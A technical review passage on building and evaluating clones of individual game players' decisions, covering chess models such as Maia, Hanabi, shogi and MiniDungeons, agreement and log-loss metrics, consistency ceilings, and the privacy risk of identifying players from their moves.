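Tang and colleagues describe their method as 250 times more data-efficient than personalised Maia, because it gets a similar gain from 20 games instead of 5,000. The ratio is closer to 120 if personalised Maia's median of 2,432 training games is used instead. The two experiments also used different starting models and different players. Neither ratio includes the data from the 1,100 prototypes, each of which could contribute up to 100,000 positions.

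The test players weren't beginners on the site, either. They had played thousands of games that year, and the team hid most of those games. Someone who has played only 20 games may still be changing quickly, so a vector fitted to those games could soon be out of date.

### How few decisions are enough

Carlson (2026), in *Matilda*, studied even shorter logs. The Matilda model takes the 16 most likely moves according to Maia-3, the newest Maia model, and adjusts their probabilities. It can use a vector of 32 numbers for each player. Carlson froze everything else and fitted vectors for 462 players who were not in the model's training data, using only each player's first few decisions. The players were rated between 1000 and 2500.

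With 10 decisions, the personal vector's log loss on later moves was 0.79% higher than the generic vector's. The two were equal at around 60 decisions, or two games, and the personal vector's loss was 0.29% lower at 100 decisions and 0.94% lower at 500. A 0.94% reduction would lower a log loss of 1.14 to about 1.13.

Carlson also tried starting each vector at the average for players of similar rating, which removed the early losses. The log loss was 0.81% better before the model had used any of the new player's decisions, and 0.83% better after ten. So the average of other players' vectors did nearly as well by itself as a neutral starting vector did after 500 of the player's own decisions. Some of the apparent benefit of a personal vector may therefore be unrelated to the individual player. Matilda had learned its style vectors from players rated above 2500, and any vector suited to ordinary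 club players would have corrected for that.

In the same units, Maia4All improved the log loss by about 3.5% using 20 games, a much bigger gain. The comparison is rough because the test positions differ, but the gap may arise because a better population model leaves less for a personal vector to add. Maia-2 uses only the current position, while Maia-3 also uses the previous seven, so its predictions can partly reflect how the player is playing that day.

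The benefit also varies by player. With longer logs, Carlson found gains of 1.39% for players rated 1000 to 1250 but only 0.28% for those rated 2250 to 2500, and suggests that weaker players choose from a wider range of reasonable moves. Among players rated above 2500, the personal vector helped 61.5% of individuals, so for more than a third the generic one was as good or better. The builder should therefore check each clone against the unadapted model on held-out decisions.

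### Better population models, and players at the top

Improving the population model can raise accuracy more than personalising an old one. Monroe and colleagues report that Maia-3 scores 57.1% and Maia-2 scores 52.0% on the same 884,049 test positions. That 5-point gap is nearly three times what Maia4All gained by adapting Maia-2 to individual players. Even the smallest Maia-3, with 5 million weights compared with Maia-2's 23 million, reached 55.4%.

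How best to personalise Maia-3 is less clear. It blends two vectors, one for very weak play and one for very strong play, according to the player's rating, instead of using eleven separate rating vectors. Monroe and colleagues say that this leaves room for modelling individual styles. A year earlier, Tang and colleagues had chosen not to use another chess model, Allie, partly because it represented ratings in the same way, which they thought might be inadequate for aspects of style other than strength. Carlson avoided the problem by leaving Maia-3 unchanged and adding the player vector to a separate network on top of it.

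Models are harder to personalise to elite players. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* fitted vectors for sixteen great players, and average agreement with their moves rose only from 45.0% with plain Maia-2 to 45.5%. (The paper calls them world champions, but half, including Viktor Korchnoi and Bent Larsen, never held the title.) Alexander Alekhine's vector raised agreement by 1.4 points, while those of Korchnoi, Larsen and José Raúl Capablanca did slightly worse than plain Maia-2. The vectors did improve results on a test that compares distributions of moves instead of individual moves.

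This small gain may be due more to the method than to the players. The paper started each vector from Maia-2's highest rating range and kept the network frozen, with no enrichment or prototypes. When Tang and colleagues skipped enrichment for ordinary Lichess players, they also gained only about half a point, even with 2,500 games per player. Maia-2 was also trained on fast online games, which differ considerably from twentieth-century tournament games.

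*Mixture of Masters* shows that larger gains are possible at this level. It fine-tuned a full copy of a 50-million-weight chess model, which reads games as text, for each of ten modern grandmasters, on about 1,200 to 11,000 games per player. Average agreement rose from 46.3% to 48.3%. Anish Giri's model gained 4.7 points and Alireza Firouzja's gained nothing.

Some of that improvement could have come from training on any grandmaster's games, so the paper also measured how often the other nine players' models predicted each player's moves. They averaged 46.6%, so most of the improvement was specific to the player, except for Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, whose own model did slightly worse than the other nine. The advantage of a player's own model in log loss was largest in the opening, where repertoires differ most. Personalised Maia was tested without the first ten plies, which may help explain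 why it failed with logs not much shorter than those that worked for full fine-tuning here.

The paper then joins five of these models with a router, a small network that picks two of them to use at each stage of a prediction. The mixture plays better than any of the five alone, but it is a worse clone because it no longer imitates one particular player.

McIlroy-Young and colleagues also had little success with grandmasters. They suspect that the strongest players are hard to personalise because they so often choose nearly the best move, which an ordinary chess engine already predicts well. Carlson's results fit this explanation. For players rated above 3000, Matilda's log loss was 22% lower than Maia-3's, mainly because Matilda was given Stockfish's evaluations of the candidate moves. The personal vectors then added a further improvement of about 1%.

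### Borrowing the games themselves

Maia4All borrows from similar players by averaging their vectors. Another approach is to borrow their games. Ogawa (2026), in *Data-Efficient Human-Like Policies at the Group and Individual Levels*, tried this in shogi, a Japanese relative of chess with far fewer published games. The population model, trained on 1.7 million games, matched about 56% of human moves. Ogawa then adapted it to 100 very active players as if each had only a short log, and added up to 100,000 similar games by other people to that log.

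When Ogawa simply mixed borrowed games with 100 games by the target player, the model got worse as more were added and did best with none. Ogawa suspects that the model had no way to distinguish the games that mattered most. With 10,000 borrowed games, the player's own would make up only about 1% of the training data. Ogawa mentions the option of giving the player's own games more weight, which might also have solved this.

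Training in two stages solved this problem. The model learned first from the similar games and then from the player's own, so the player's habits overrode those it had picked up from the similar games. For players with 100 games, accuracy was still rising at 100,000 borrowed games, the most Ogawa tried.

The result also depended on how Ogawa measured similarity. One method compared hand-made features, such as how many squares a player's pieces controlled and how often each kind of piece moved. The other used a network trained to recognise players by their moves, and this network turned each game into a list of numbers. Borrowing from players chosen with the network helped more, and it still helped players with 500 games of their own, while the hand-made features helped only up to about 100 games.

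The same order of training works in poker. In *Team of Rivals*, Shapira, Rom and colleagues (2026) got poor results when they cloned each expert from that expert's hands alone, so they first trained a general model and then fine-tuned it for each of eight experts.

### Choosing a method

Accuracy scores from different test sets can't be used to rank these methods. For example, Maia-2 without any adaptation scores 52.0% on the positions used for Maia-3, 51.5% on those used for Maia4All, and 45.0% on the games of the sixteen elite players. The test sets differ in their players and in their rules for leaving out openings and moves made in a hurry. Personalised Maia's score of 58.0% therefore doesn't show that it is better than Maia4All, which scores 53.2%.

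Perplexities, too, can be compared reliably only between models tested on the same decisions. McIlroy-Young and colleagues report a perplexity of 2.15 for Maia outside the opening, far below the 5.45 that Tang and colleagues found. The two papers may not be measuring the same thing, because the earlier one also reports a perplexity of 0.92 in the opening, and perplexity cannot be lower than 1.

The evidence suggests roughly the following choices. The thresholds come from chess, where each player makes about 40 decisions per game, and they could be quite different in another game.

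| Length of the log | No population model exists | A population model exists |
|---|---|---|
| Under 60 decisions | Hand-made factors, with weights that the player or an expert guesses | The population model, perhaps with a vector averaged from similar players |
| 60 to 20,000 decisions | Hand-made factors, with weights fitted to the log | A player vector, with the shared weights frozen |
| 20,000 to 100,000 decisions | Collect other people's games and train a population model first | A player vector, and a test of whether training the shared weights helps |
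| Over 100,000 decisions | As above | Full fine-tuning |

A player vector works much better if the builder first enriches the population model, which requires long logs from a varied group of other players. Without those logs, borrowing similar games in a separate first stage is a reasonable substitute.

A population model can be trained on fewer games than the millions used for Maia. Ogawa estimates that a board game needs at least a few thousand. A model trained on so few will make blunders that people rarely make, but mixing its probabilities with those of a very strong program removes many of these blunders. For a model trained on 10,000 shogi games, this raised agreement with the moves of the best players in the study by 16 percentage points.

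Kantack's 376 decisions fall in the second row of the table. Hand-made factors were a sensible choice for them, and they remain the better one for anyone who wants to read the result. But researchers have since trained population models of Hanabi players, and a builder could now use both. Matilda adds its corrections to Maia-3's scores, so with corrections of zero it reproduces Maia-3 exactly. The same construction would work with Kantack's factors:

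p(a | s) ∝ p_pop(a | s) · exp(h · w)

Here p_pop is the population model's probability for an action, and h and w are Kantack's factors and weights as before. If every weight is zero, the clone plays like the population. A prior that favours weights near zero would keep the clone close to the population except where there is evidence in the log that this player acts differently.

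## Measuring agreement with recorded decisions

Kantack's 64.2% and most of the chess scores so far are measurements of agreement. For N recorded decisions, the formula is

A = (1/N) Σ 1[aᵢ = argmaxₐ p(a | sᵢ)]

Each term in the sum is 1 when the policy's top-ranked action is the one the person took, and 0 otherwise. The definition doesn't specify which decisions to include, and that choice can change the score by more than many of the improvements researchers report.

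### Which decisions to count

The builder should split a log into training and test data by game, not by decision. Neighbouring decisions in a game involve nearly the same situation, so splitting them at random would put near-copies of the training data into the test. McIlroy-Young and colleagues split by game. They also set aside the games from December 2020, which were later than any they trained on, because a model could score well on old games and still be out of date. The personal models scored 0.5 to 1.1 points higher on the later games.

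A forced move, where only one action is legal, provides no information about a player. Forced moves are rare in chess, making up 658 of the 106,391 positions in *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* (2020), a comparison of human players with a chess engine. Including forced moves at that rate would raise an agreement score of 53% by about 0.3 percentage points. Hanabi has no forced moves, since a player can always choose which card to play.

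A test set with more easily predicted moves would give the same model a higher agreement score. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) reports that the chess model Allie matched human moves 55.7% of the time overall, but 87% of the time when the person promoted a pawn and 92% when the person repeated a position for the third time, which allows a draw. Reporting obvious and open decisions separately is better than removing the obvious ones, because a clone still has to get those right.

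Chess researchers usually leave out the first ten plies and moves made with less than 30 seconds on the clock, since moves made that quickly may be almost random. This makes sense for studying how people handle new positions. But a clone for tournament preparation should reproduce the opponent's openings, and perhaps also how they play when short of time, so its builder should include both kinds of moves when measuring agreement.

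The measure also needs a rule for ties. Cyclone gives the same score to discarding any card that nobody has hinted at, so several discards can easily tie for the top score. Suppose three do, and the player discards the oldest of those cards. The decision could count as a full match, because the player's choice is among the top-scoring moves, or as a third of a match, because a random choice among them would be right a third of the time. The fractional rule is fairer than counting a full match or taking the first card in the program's list, which would make the result depend on how the programmer numbered the cards.

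A looser measure, top-k agreement, counts a match whenever the person's action is among the policy's k highest-ranked actions. *Predicting Human Chess Moves* (2025) uses the top three because a position often has several plausible moves. That is reasonable for a tool that suggests likely replies, but it hides much of what distinguishes one player from another. In *Amadeus*, the general model's top five included the grandmasters' moves 95% of the time before any adaptation to the player. A personal model could therefore gain at most five percentage points on that measure, even if it ranked the five moves much better.

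### What to compare the score with

The lowest baseline is chance, which is the average of 1/n over the test decisions, where n is the number of legal actions in each. With all 20 Hanabi actions available, chance is 5%. It rises to 10% when the team has no information tokens and so can't give hints.

A strong agent that never trained on human games shows how much agreement comes from good play alone. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested Leela, a chess engine that learned by playing itself, and the best version matched 46% of human moves. That is a higher rate than any version of Stockfish achieved, and it equals the lowest rate for any Maia within the range of ratings the Maias covered.

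The hardest baseline to beat is the nearest population model, because it already predicts what players of similar strength tend to do. Personalised Maia's best score, 58.0%, was only about 5 points above that baseline.

The clone's 64.2% agreement with Kantack's decisions is far above chance, but it's unclear how much of it is specific to him. He had no population model to compare the clone with, and other versions of Cyclone also showed considerable agreement with his decisions.

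### How precise is 64.2%?

If the 376 decisions were independent, the standard error of Kantack's score would be

√(0.642 × 0.358 / 376) = 0.0247,

or about 2.5 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 59.4% to 69.0%.

The real interval is wider because decisions cluster in games. One confusing hint can lead to several unusual decisions in a row, and the clone may miss them all. If each game contributes m decisions, and matches within a game have a correlation of ρ, the variance grows by a factor of

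1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Suppose the log contains 12 games of about 31 decisions each and, for illustration, that ρ is 0.05. The factor is then 2.5, so the log is about as informative as 150 independent decisions, and the margin grows from 4.8 to 7.7 points. To avoid guessing ρ, we can have a program draw whole games at random from the log, with replacement, and recalculate the agreement, repeating this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results gives an interval that allows for clustering, although it will be rough with only a dozen games. The interval does not correct for choosing the weights on the same decisions.

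When there are many players, the builder can also treat each player as one trial. McIlroy-Young and colleagues did this and found that personal models beat the Maia model trained on 1900-rated players by 4.2 ± 1.0 points.

### Comparing two agents on the same decisions

Suppose clone A matches 242 of 376 decisions and clone B matches 256, a lead of 3.7 percentage points for B. If each clone were tested on a different log of this size, the margin of error on the difference would be 6.8 points, so the lead could easily be due to chance. The logs might also differ in difficulty.

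If both clones are tested on the same log, only the decisions that exactly one of them matched affect the difference between their scores. If there are 20 of these and B matched 17, the margin shrinks to 2.3 points and B is probably the better predictor. If there are 100 and B matched 57, B has the same lead, but the margin is 5.2 points and the result is inconclusive. These margins also assume independent decisions, so it's safer to resample whole games here too.

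Two models with similar scores can make very different predictions. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that the Maias trained on players rated 1100 and 1900 chose the same move in only 65% of positions, although their best scores were 50.8% and 52.9%. Others can make this comparison if a builder publishes the result for each decision as well as the total.

### The ceiling

Even a perfect model can't reach 100% agreement with an inconsistent player. Suppose a player in some situation hints with probability 0.6, discards with probability 0.3 and plays a card with probability 0.1. A policy that always predicts the hint is right 60% of the time. Nothing can beat that, because any other prediction is right less often and a mixture of predictions only averages their success rates. If q(a | s) is the player's true probability of taking action a in situation s, the highest possible agreement is

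M = the average over situations of maxₐ q(a | s).

Now suppose that a perfect clone doesn't always take its favourite action, but samples, which means it picks actions at random with the player's own probabilities. It matches the player if both hint (0.6 × 0.6), both discard (0.3 × 0.3) or both play (0.1 × 0.1). These add up to 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46. In general, a perfect clone that samples scores

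C = the average over situations of Σₐ q(a | s)².

C is also the player's self-consistency, the rate at which they would repeat their own choice in the same situation, because the perfect clone chooses with the same probabilities as the player would on a second visit. A policy that always predicts the player's favourite choice can therefore agree with the player more often than the player would agree with themselves. In this example, that policy scores 60%, although it never discards or plays a card, while the clone that behaves exactly like the player scores 46%. Builders should say which of the two they tested.

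The two quantities constrain each other. The sum of the squares is never larger than the largest probability, and never smaller than that probability squared, so

C ≤ M ≤ √C.

A self-consistency of 46% puts the ceiling somewhere between 46% and 68%.

The ceiling also depends on the model's inputs. If a player hints whenever their partner has just hinted, and otherwise discards, their choices may appear random given only the cards and tokens. A model that also takes the previous turn as input could predict every choice.

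### Estimating self-consistency

If a player has met a situation several times, self-consistency is the share of pairs of visits on which they did the same thing. With n visits, of which nₐ led to action a, the estimate is

Ĉ = Σₐ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1)).

If five visits produce four hints and one discard, 6 of the 10 pairs of visits match, so the estimate is 60%. Squaring the observed shares, 0.8 and 0.2, and adding the results would give 68%, which is too high because it also compares each visit with itself.

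The ceiling is harder to estimate. The share of visits on which the player took their most common action overestimates it when there are few visits. For the player with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, this share averages 73% after two visits, while the true ceiling is 60%. With so few repeats, it's better to estimate C and use the inequality to find a range for M.

*CogniPlay* (Rautureau and Piette, 2025) criticises the original Maia results for leaving out a ceiling and suggests estimating it from the self-consistency of the data. For a clone of one player, the repeated decisions have to come from that player, because pooling players would count differences between them as inconsistency and make the ceiling look too low.

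Ordinary play rarely provides the repeats. In chess they come mostly from openings, where players are probably more consistent than usual. *Reason to Play* (2026), which studied people learning new games, says that estimating a similar ceiling for brain recordings was intractable with its data. Different players soon reached different situations, and people who retried a level already knew more than they had the first time. The paper suggests collecting repeated attempts after a player has mastered the game.

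For a Hanabi clone, a retest would be simpler. The builder could show the player 100 situations from their own log a few weeks later and ask what they would do now. If they repeated about 70% of their choices, the margin of error would be roughly 9 points.

### Retests in surveys and economic games

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) show how to use a retest. They had a language model simulate 1,052 American adults and compared its answers to a long survey with each person's own. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they repeated 79.5% of their answers. The best simulations without special training, which used a two-hour interview and the person's answers to other questions, matched 72.8%.

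Dividing 72.8 by 79.5 gives 92% of the participants' own consistency. An earlier version of the study reported 85% for simulations based on interviews. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that this figure was also relative to the participants' consistency, not the share of answers that matched.

Such ratios can make a simulation look more personal than it is. Giving everyone the most common answer to each question matched 59.3% of answers, which is already 75% of the participants' consistency. A better measure is how much of the distance from that baseline to the retest the simulation covered:

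(72.8 − 59.3) / (79.5 − 59.3) = 67%.

The retest score isn't an upper limit on a predictor's accuracy either. If the two sets of answers were independent draws from the same probabilities, a perfect predictor could score anywhere from 79.5% to 89%, so the ratio of its score to the retest score could exceed 100%.

Park and colleagues also measured self-consistency in five economic games played for real money, with decisions such as how much to share or how far to trust someone. On a scale from 0 to 1, participants' choices differed by 0.21 on average between the two occasions. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, so people's own earlier choices predicted them only moderately better than the group average did. The simulations without special training had errors of 0.27 to 0.29, so the interviews and surveys didn't make them more accurate than the group average here.

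Kantack did not measure his own self-consistency, and neither Maia's developers nor Tang and colleagues measured their chess players' self-consistency. Tang and colleagues argue that the best possible score when predicting amateurs is far below 100%, which is very plausible. But nobody can say how close 58% in chess or 64.2% in Hanabi is to the best possible score.

### Why log loss rewards the true probabilities

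On average, log loss is lowest when the clone's probabilities equal the player's own, and a short proof shows why. If the true probabilities are q and the clone's are p, the expected log loss in one situation is −Σ q ln p. A clone with the true probabilities would have a loss of −Σ q ln q. Any other clone's loss is higher by

Σ q ln(q / p).

This excess, −Σ q ln(p / q), can't be negative, and it is zero only when p and q are the same. Because ln x is never more than x − 1, Σ q ln(p / q) is never more than Σ (p − q), which is zero when both sets of probabilities add up to 1.

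The table compares three clones of the player who hints, discards and plays with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

| Clone's probabilities | Agreement, always taking the favourite | Agreement, sampling | Log loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 60% | 46% | 0.90 | 2.45 |
| 0.6, 0.1, 0.3 | 60% | 42% | 1.12 | 3.06 |
| 0.9, 0.05, 0.05 | 60% | 56% | 1.26 | 3.53 |

Ordinary agreement doesn't distinguish between the three clones. Agreement with sampled actions is highest for the overconfident clone in the bottom row, so a builder who tuned a sampling clone to maximise it would make the clone more predictable than the person. Only log loss and perplexity rank the perfect clone first.

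Nobody knows what log loss a perfect clone of a real player would have. But that loss is the same baseline for all clones that use the same information, so it cancels when a builder compares two of them. The clone with the lower expected loss is closer to the player's true probabilities, however inconsistent the player is.

A few unexpected decisions can dominate log loss. If a clone gives one action a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the player takes it, this adds 0.024 to the average loss over 376 decisions. Carlson's personal vectors gained only about 0.011 from 500 decisions. It's therefore worth reporting agreement as well, and checking whether a handful of decisions accounts for a difference in log loss.

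Models can also be checked for calibration. Actions given a probability of 70% should happen about 70% of the time. McIlroy-Young and colleagues found that the personalised models' probabilities matched their accuracy well, but so did ordinary Maia's. Good calibration therefore doesn't show that a model has captured anything about a particular person.

### Does the clone predict its own player best?

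A more direct test of individuality is whether a player's own clone predicts that player's moves better than other players' clones do. McIlroy-Young and colleagues ran all 400 personal chess models on held-out games from each player, and attributed the games to the player whose model predicted the most moves correctly. The table shows how often this was right, compared with 0.25% for a random guess.

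| Games used | All moves | Moves after ply 10 | Moves after ply 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 86% | 47% | 11% |
| 30 | 94% | 81% | 26% |
| 100 | 98% | 95% | 55% |

Using all the moves from 100 games, the models identified 98.3% of players. Much of the success with few games came from openings. After ply 30, where almost every position was new, the models identified only 11% of players from ten games. That is still 44 times better than chance, so the models had learned some habits beyond memorised moves.

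Skill differences alone don't explain the result, since a simpler classifier that used only the size of each player's mistakes was right at most 1.4% of the time. When the team kept only blunders, moves that lowered the player's chances of winning by more than 10 percentage points, identification accuracy from 100 games rose from 98.3% to 98.9%.

McIlroy-Young and colleagues think this suggests that mistakes are the most distinctive moves. The increase is only two or three players out of 400, so it's weak evidence that mistakes are more revealing than other moves. It's more striking that mistakes alone were enough, since they made up only about 35% of moves. Some of them may have been unsound openings that a player repeated in many games.

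The recorded games contain more information about individuals than these clones captured. In *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style*, McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained a network only to recognise players. It turns each game into a list of 512 numbers, averages the lists for a set of games, and finds the known player with the most similar average. Using 100 games from each of the same 400 players and ignoring the first 15 moves, it identified 95% of the players, compared with 55% for the personal models. It can't choose a move, so it isn't a clone. The gap suggests that the personal models missed many individual habits, though the network also had the advantage of being trained to identify players.

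The identity test doesn't show how large a clone's advantage is. In *Amadeus*, the vector for each of eight grandmasters gave a lower log loss on that player's games than any of the other seven vectors did. The chance of this happening by luck is about 1 in 17 million, but the average advantage over the other players' vectors was 0.004 with one method and 0.020 with the other. With about 47,000 positions, a test can detect a difference between players that an opponent would never notice, so builders should report the margin as well as the ranking.

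### How many moves identification takes

McIlroy-Young and colleagues also calculated how many moves are enough to guarantee a certain success rate under simple assumptions. Each model predicts other players' moves correctly with probability p, which is at least 0.5, and its own player's with probability p(1 + ε). All the predictions are independent. With n players and m moves, the argument goes as follows:

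1. Set a threshold of pm(1 + ε/2) correct predictions, halfway between what the right model and a wrong one should score.
2. The probability that the right model fails to beat the threshold is below exp(−ε²m/16), by a standard result called a Chernoff bound.
3. The probability that a particular wrong model reaches it is below exp(−ε²m/24).
4. Adding up these risks for all n models gives a total below n · exp(−ε²m/24).

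To keep the total below δ, it's enough to have

m > (24/ε²) [ln n + ln(1/δ)].

The paper's example has 400 players and models that are right 50% of the time on other players and 55% on their own, so ε is 0.1. For 90% confidence, δ is 0.1 and the bound is

2,400 × (ln 400 + ln 10) = 2,400 × (5.99 + 2.30) ≈ 19,900 moves.

The paper prints ln(100) instead of ln(10). Using ln(100) would correspond to 99% confidence and give about 25,400 moves, which contradicts the paper's statement that fewer than 20,000 are enough.

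At 40 decisions per game, 19,900 moves is about 500 games. This bound is conservative because it is a guarantee. Under the same assumptions, a normal approximation gives about 2,400 moves, or 60 games, which fits the experiment better. Using moves after ply 10, the models identified 81% of players with 30 games and 95% with 100.

A Hanabi builder could also use the approximation to estimate how many decisions a log like Kantack's would need to identify its player. Suppose four colleagues had clones too, and each clone correctly predicted 50% of other players' decisions. If each clone was 5 percentage points more accurate on its own player, identifying the player with 90% confidence would take about 760 decisions, twice as many as Kantack recorded. If it was 10 points more accurate, about 190 would be enough.

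### The privacy risk

If an identity test succeeds, removing the names from a log doesn't make it anonymous, because anyone who has other games by the same person may be able to match them to the games in the log. Many active chess players have more than one account, perhaps to try out new ideas in private, and McIlroy-Young and colleagues warn that their recognition network could link these accounts. They add that marginalised people often benefit most from anonymity, so they may have the most to lose.

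The risk of identification depends on how many candidates there are. Without seeing the first 15 moves, the network identified 86% of players it hadn't trained on from among 2,844 candidates, and 54% in a test with 41,184. In both tests, the right player was always among the candidates, which may not be true in real life. But someone who already suspects a few people has a much easier task.

Players can partly avoid being identified by changing their openings. When the team divided a player's games as White by whether they began with the king's pawn or the queen's pawn, the two sets looked as different, on average, as the games of two different people. But this requires playing unfamiliar openings on one of the accounts, and a player who occasionally forgets may still be identified.

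A clone can help identify its player even if the log stays private. McIlroy-Young and colleagues replaced the usernames of the players they modelled, but the games are still public on Lichess. Anyone who obtained one of the personal models could run it on games from likely accounts and look for the account whose moves it predicts unusually well.

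## Where agreement and human-like play come apart

A clone can agree with many of a player's decisions without having learned anything specific to that player. It can also score well while missing a habit that the player's partners rely on. Better test data doesn't solve either problem, because the agreement score still averages over very different kinds of decisions.

### Agreement that comes from playing sensibly

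The versions of Cyclone that Kantack trained for other purposes also agreed with many of his decisions, but *Instructive artificial intelligence (AI) for human training, assistance, and explainability* and Kantack's own paper show their scores only in bar charts. The only score in the text of either paper is the clone's 64.2%, which was the highest of all the versions.

The weights show how such agreement can arise. Suppose a player holds a card that is certain to fit on its stack, and the team has no information tokens. Ignoring minor factors, the clone gives 1 point for playing the card and at most 0.35 for discarding another. The self-play version gives 11 and 0.8. Both play the card, as nearly any sensible person would. If Kantack played it too, both versions match him, but we learn nothing about his style from that.

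If the team instead has all eight tokens and no hint has singled the card out, the clone gives any hint 4 points for the tokens alone, so it hints. The self-play version still plays the card. Kantack's move here would be evidence for one set of weights over the other.

A builder can find these revealing decisions by running both versions on held-out games and keeping the situations where they choose differently. If the clone matches the player's choice in 60 of 100 such situations and the self-play version matches it in 25, the clone has learned something about the player. If the figures are 45 and 40, it has learned little, even if its overall score is high.

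Agreement that comes from sensible play still counts, because Kantack does play cards that are certain to fit, and a clone that didn't would be a poor copy of him. Someone who only wants to predict a teammate's next action doesn't need to know whether good sense or personal habit explains a correct prediction. The 64.2% figure is misleading only as a measure of what the clone learned about Kantack in particular.

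### Steps, goals and totals

The same problem is easier to measure in MiniDungeons, a small game in which players walk through a maze, fight monsters, drink potions, collect treasure and leave by an exit. For *Personas versus Clones for Player Decision Modeling* (2014), Holmgård, Liapis and colleagues used records of 38 people who had each played ten levels. They trained each clone on nine of one person's levels and tested it on the tenth. They also trained five "personas" to pursue only goals that the designers had chosen, such as killing monsters or leaving quickly, without using any human play data.

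The clones matched 77% of people's steps, and the best-fitting persona matched 75%. The treasure-collecting persona fit best for 326 of the 380 records. So an agent with a goal most players shared did almost as well as a separate clone of each player.

Holmgård and colleagues also questioned whether steps are the right thing to compare. If a player walks ten squares to a treasure, an agent heading for a monster might share the first eight steps, and so match 80% of the player's steps while pursuing a different goal. Conversely, an agent heading for the same treasure as the player may take many different steps. If the treasure lies three squares to the right and three down across open floor, there are 20 equally short routes to it.

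They therefore added a tactical measure, which puts the agent in the player's situation, lets it move until it reaches a monster, potion, treasure or exit, and checks whether the player went to the same one next. In *Evolving Models of Player Decision Making*, Holmgård, Liapis and colleagues (2016) added a strategic measure, which compares totals for the whole level: monsters fought, treasures collected, steps taken, and whether the player survived and reached the exit. They also trained clones on each of the three measures. In addition, they fitted each single-level agent to one person's record of one level and tested it on that same record.

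| Agent | Trained to match | Steps | Next goal | Totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of five personas | The designers' goals | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Clone | Steps | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Clone | Next goal | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Clone | Totals | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Single-level agent | Steps | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Single-level agent | Next goal | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Single-level agent | Totals | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.85 |

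The clones trained on steps were 2 points ahead of the personas on steps and 4 points ahead on goals, but 9 points behind on totals. Even the clones trained on totals scored below the personas on totals.

This reversal is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers picked the best of the five personas for each record after seeing how well each fitted, but made no such choice among clones. On steps this made little difference, because the treasure collector nearly always fitted best. On totals, another persona fitted best in 159 of the 380 records, so the choice probably helped much more. A fairer test would choose each player's persona using the nine training levels.

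Another reversal appears only in the 2014 paper, where the single-level agents trained on steps came first on steps but last on goals, with 0.61. The 2016 paper gives 0.73 for the same kind of agent, which puts these agents ahead of the clones again, but it doesn't explain the change.

Matching a player's steps preserved most of the information about what the player wanted, since clones trained on steps did as well on goals as clones trained on goals. Matching totals preserved less. In one example, an agent matched a player's totals perfectly but took a noticeably different route through the level. Holmgård and colleagues conclude that steps and goals may be the most relevant measures for this game.

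The problem should be smaller in chess or Hanabi, where a single action is closer to a whole decision than one step along a corridor is, but it remains. In Hanabi, Ana might be able to single out Ben's red 2 by either its colour or its number. If she names the colour and her clone names the number, this counts as a miss in the agreement score, although Ben may well respond in the same way. Someone building a Hanabi agent could report a second score that treats two hints as equal when they single out the same card. This score should not replace the ordinary one, because some players also use the choice between colour and number as a signal.

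### Comparing collections of moves

*Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* objects to agreement because it penalises the natural variation in human play. The paper compares whole collections of moves instead, in five steps:

1. Describe each move by the board before and after it. A board takes 8 × 8 × 18 = 1,152 numbers, so a move takes 2,304.
2. Compress these to 128 numbers with an autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild its input from a shorter description.
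3. Reduce the 128 numbers to two with UMAP, a method that tries to keep similar items close together. Each move is now a point on a flat map.
4. Divide the map into a 15 × 15 grid and calculate the share of moves that fall in each of the 225 cells. Call the shares P for the champion's training games and Q for the moves being tested.
5. Calculate the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two sets of shares:

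D = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

M is the average of P and Q in each cell. The divergence is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when the two collections have no cell in common. For example, on a map with two cells, if a player's moves split 60–40 and a model's split 80–20, M is 70–30 and the divergence is about 0.035.

The paper applied this to the sixteen elite players from the earlier experiment with player vectors. It also added a search that explored 100 continuations from each position, skipped moves to which the model assigned a probability below 1%, and chose the move it had explored most often.

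| Moves compared with the champion's training games | Average divergence | Agreement with the champion's moves |
|---|---|---|
| The champion's own moves in the test games | 0.046 | – |
| Maia-2 | 0.159 | 45.0% |
| Maia-2 with a player vector | 0.141 | 45.5% |
| Maia-2 with a player vector and search | 0.101 | 26.3% |

With search, the model chose the champion's move far less often, but the overall distribution of its moves was closer to the champion's. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* suggests that search may favour moves typical of the player even when it doesn't choose the player's exact move. It also notes that part of the closer match may come from smoothing, since both the search and the compression can spread moves more evenly over the map.

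The paper also compared each champion's training games with every champion's test games. The divergence was at most 0.069 when both sets came from the same champion and at least 0.101 when they came from different champions, so the measure distinguishes between champions. On average, the model with search was as far from the champion it copied as the two most similar champions were from each other. Nine of the sixteen models were closer than that, but none came within the range found for a single player. The closest, the model of Bent Larsen, had a divergence of 0.077.

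The 0.069 limit is partly noise. It is Bobby Fischer's figure, and the next highest is José Raúl Capablanca's. Their agreement scores also have the widest error margins, which suggests that they had the fewest test moves. Shares calculated from fewer moves vary more by chance, so a player with a short log will seem less consistent with their own play.

The table also doesn't show that search made the models more like particular people, because the paper measured each model's distance only from its own champion. If search also brought Mikhail Tal's model closer to Anatoly Karpov's games, it would be making the moves more varied rather than more like Tal's. The paper didn't test plain Maia-2 with search, which would show how much of the gain is unrelated to the player vector.

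A simpler explanation is that the models without search always chose their most likely move. That makes any player look too regular, as with the clone that always hints because hinting is the most common choice. Sampling moves from the models' own probabilities would have restored some variety without search. If sampling alone reduced the divergence from 0.141 to about 0.10, there would be no need to suppose that search had captured anyone's style.

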